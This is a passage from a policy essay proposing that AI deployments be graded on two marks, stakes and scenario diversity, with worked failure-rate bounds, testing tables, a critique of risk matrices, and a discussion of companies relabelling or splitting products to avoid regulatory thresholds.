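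Coverage doesn't account for conditions that the company left off its list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing risk standards for AI mostly address narrow systems, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company can therefore report 100% coverage of a domain that leaves out half of what its users do. An auditor could check for this after release by measuring how much real use falls outside the written domain.

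*The number of tools and permissions* is the easiest measure to take. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's impact and human oversight by reading the code that connects it to its tools, without running the agent. A regulator could count tools the same way and get an answer on the first day.

The number of tools an agent has can be a very poor measure of scenario diversity. An agent with a web browser encounters far more variety than one with twenty tools that each read one database table, and a chatbot can receive any kind of question without having any tools. Tools and permissions are better evidence of what an agent could damage, so a grade should count them mainly under stakes.

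For a product in use, the best of these measures is probably the unseen share under published sorting rules, supported by a check on use outside the written domain. For a new product, a regulator has to rely on the written domain and on whether the system can recognise and reject anything outside it.

### How the two marks would work together

A regulator could use the marks the way IEC 61508 uses danger and complexity. Stakes would determine the highest acceptable failure rate, and diversity would determine what evidence a company needs to show that its system stays below that rate.

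Let U be the unseen share and b the upper bound on the failure rate in familiar cases. If nobody knows how the system handles unfamiliar cases, it could fail in all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − U) × b + U

Suppose two systems each pass all of 30,000 tests on familiar cases, which makes b 0.01%. The narrow system from the earlier invented example has an unseen share of 0.5%, so its overall rate could be up to 0.51%. The open-ended system has an unseen share of 20%, so its overall rate could be up to 20.01%. More tests on familiar cases would hardly change either figure.

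The open-ended system needs evidence about unfamiliar cases, which an outside laboratory could supply by testing it on kinds of case that its developers have never seen. The table shows how well each system would have to perform, and roughly how many of these tests it would have to pass without a failure.

| Highest acceptable overall failure rate | Narrow system | Open-ended system |
|---|---|---|
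| 1% (moderate stakes) | No tests needed | Under 5% of unfamiliar cases: 60 tests |
| 0.1% (high stakes) | Under 18% of unfamiliar cases: 17 tests | Under 0.46% of unfamiliar cases: 650 tests |

Higher stakes and greater diversity each add to the testing burden for separate reasons, which a company can see and act on. It can, for example, reduce the number of tests by limiting what its system accepts. The calculation assumes that the laboratory's cases resemble the unfamiliar ones that will arrive, and that the estimate of the unseen share is accurate. It also counts only failures that a grader can recognise.

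### Grading the four examples

Two grades for diversity are probably enough, because the measures aren't precise enough to support finer ones. A deployment could count as narrow if its unseen share is below 1% and it rejects inputs outside its written domain, and as open-ended otherwise. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and a regulator would have to adjust it after seeing data from real products.

| Deployment | Stakes | Diversity | Duties |
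|---|---|---|---|
| Gas meter reader | Low | Narrow | An accuracy test and an easy way to dispute a bill |
| Retinal screener | High | Narrow | Outside approval against a fixed accuracy standard, and new tests when the cameras or patients change |
| Consumer chatbot | Moderate, with rare grave cases | Open-ended | Tests on unfamiliar requests, staged release, and regular outside review of a sample of conversations |
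| Driverless taxi | High | Open-ended | A safety case and approval for each area, staged release, and continuous monitoring |

The duties for the screener and the taxi would change little, because medical and vehicle regulators already require most of them. The chatbot's duties would change most, because its provider would have to measure how often it fails and let someone else check the result, in addition to meeting the EU's transparency duties.

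A single mark can't describe the chatbot's stakes, which range from a bad recipe to a bad reply to someone in crisis. A regulator could grade the product as a whole as moderate and name a few situations, such as suicide and medicine doses, that must meet the high-stakes limit. This would cover the serious cases that people already know about, but the outside review of conversations would have to find the others.

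Marks also need to follow changes in use, like those in the earlier examples of the sepsis model and the restaurant ordering system.

### Grades can put hazards in the wrong order

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a coloured table called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank the smaller of two risks higher.

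One of his cases uses the simplest possible matrix. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a low risk if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose severe hazards are rarer, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is a medium risk, with an expected harm of 0.065. A hazard with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is a low risk, but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. Under this assumption, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a regulator deciding which of the two to address first would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

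This pattern is likely among AI products, because developers work hardest to prevent the most severe failures. Novelli and colleagues' table has the same weakness. It puts a major harm with a probability of up to 20% in the limited tier and a light harm with a probability of 60% to 80% in the high tier. When they score the importance of principles, they set "major" at 16 and "light" at 1. If severities followed the same scale, a major harm with a 15% probability would have an expected harm of 2.4, yet the table puts it in a lower tier than a light harm with a 70% probability, which would have an expected harm of 0.7.

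Keeping stakes and diversity as separate marks avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to merge them into one colour. But a regulator still can't tell from the marks which of two deployments does more harm. The marks leave out how often the system fails in familiar cases and how many people use it, so a taxi that rarely fails in those cases would get the same marks as one that often does. A regulator should use the marks to decide what evidence to demand, and then use that evidence to estimate the harm.

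### Companies can relabel or split a product

A second mark gives companies something else to manipulate. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* predicts that companies will break up, modularise or rename risky systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, but it gives no data on how often they do this.

Relabelling is easiest before release, when a regulator has only the company's description. A company could call a general chatbot a "recipe assistant" and let it answer anything. A regulator could respond by treating every new product as open-ended unless the company shows that it rejects requests outside its stated purpose. This burden of proof is fair for a large developer but could be heavy for a small one whose product is simple. After release, the regulator could check the log to see whether people use the product for recipes.

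Splitting a deployment into parts lowers some measures of scenario diversity but barely changes others. Suppose a company divides an assistant into 20 modules that each handle a twentieth of the requests. Each module has fewer tools and handles fewer kinds of request, so counting either would make all 20 look narrow. The unseen share would barely change. If the assistant's log had 10,000 cases and 2,000 kinds that appeared only once, its unseen share would be 20%. Each module would have about 500 cases and 100 such kinds, which also gives 20%.

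The company could instead send every unusual request to one module. If 19 modules handled 7,600 familiar requests and the last one handled the other 2,400, including all 2,000 of the unusual ones, the last module's unseen share would be 83%. The other 19 would count as narrow, which might be accurate for most of them. The regulator would then know which module to examine. It would also have to test the software that routes requests, because a crisis sent to the recipe module could turn out worse than one sent to a general assistant.

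### The cost of a second mark

Novelli and colleagues accept that detailed risk assessment could complicate the EU's procedures and deter companies from deploying AI in the short run. They expect more accurate tiers to save money later, but don't estimate how much. To reduce the burden, they suggest that EU institutions specify the main risk factors for each area in advance, that companies automate part of the work, and that a few companies try the method first.

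A diversity mark would require someone to write the sorting rules, apply them to private conversations and repeat the work as use changed. It would also cause disputes, because companies could argue at length about whether two requests are of the same kind, and a product close to the 1% threshold could change grade from one sample to the next. A list of uses is much harder to dispute, although the EU's long draft guidelines on its own list show that a single axis isn't necessarily simple.

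The expense is hardest to justify where a specialist regulator already examines how a product will be used. For example, a drone operator already has to describe each operation, and a carmaker has to describe its operational design domain. Regulators could start with general chatbots and agents that have very many users, where the expense is easiest to justify because the cost of sorting a sample of conversations doesn't rise with the number of users. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and a similar threshold would exempt nearly every small developer.
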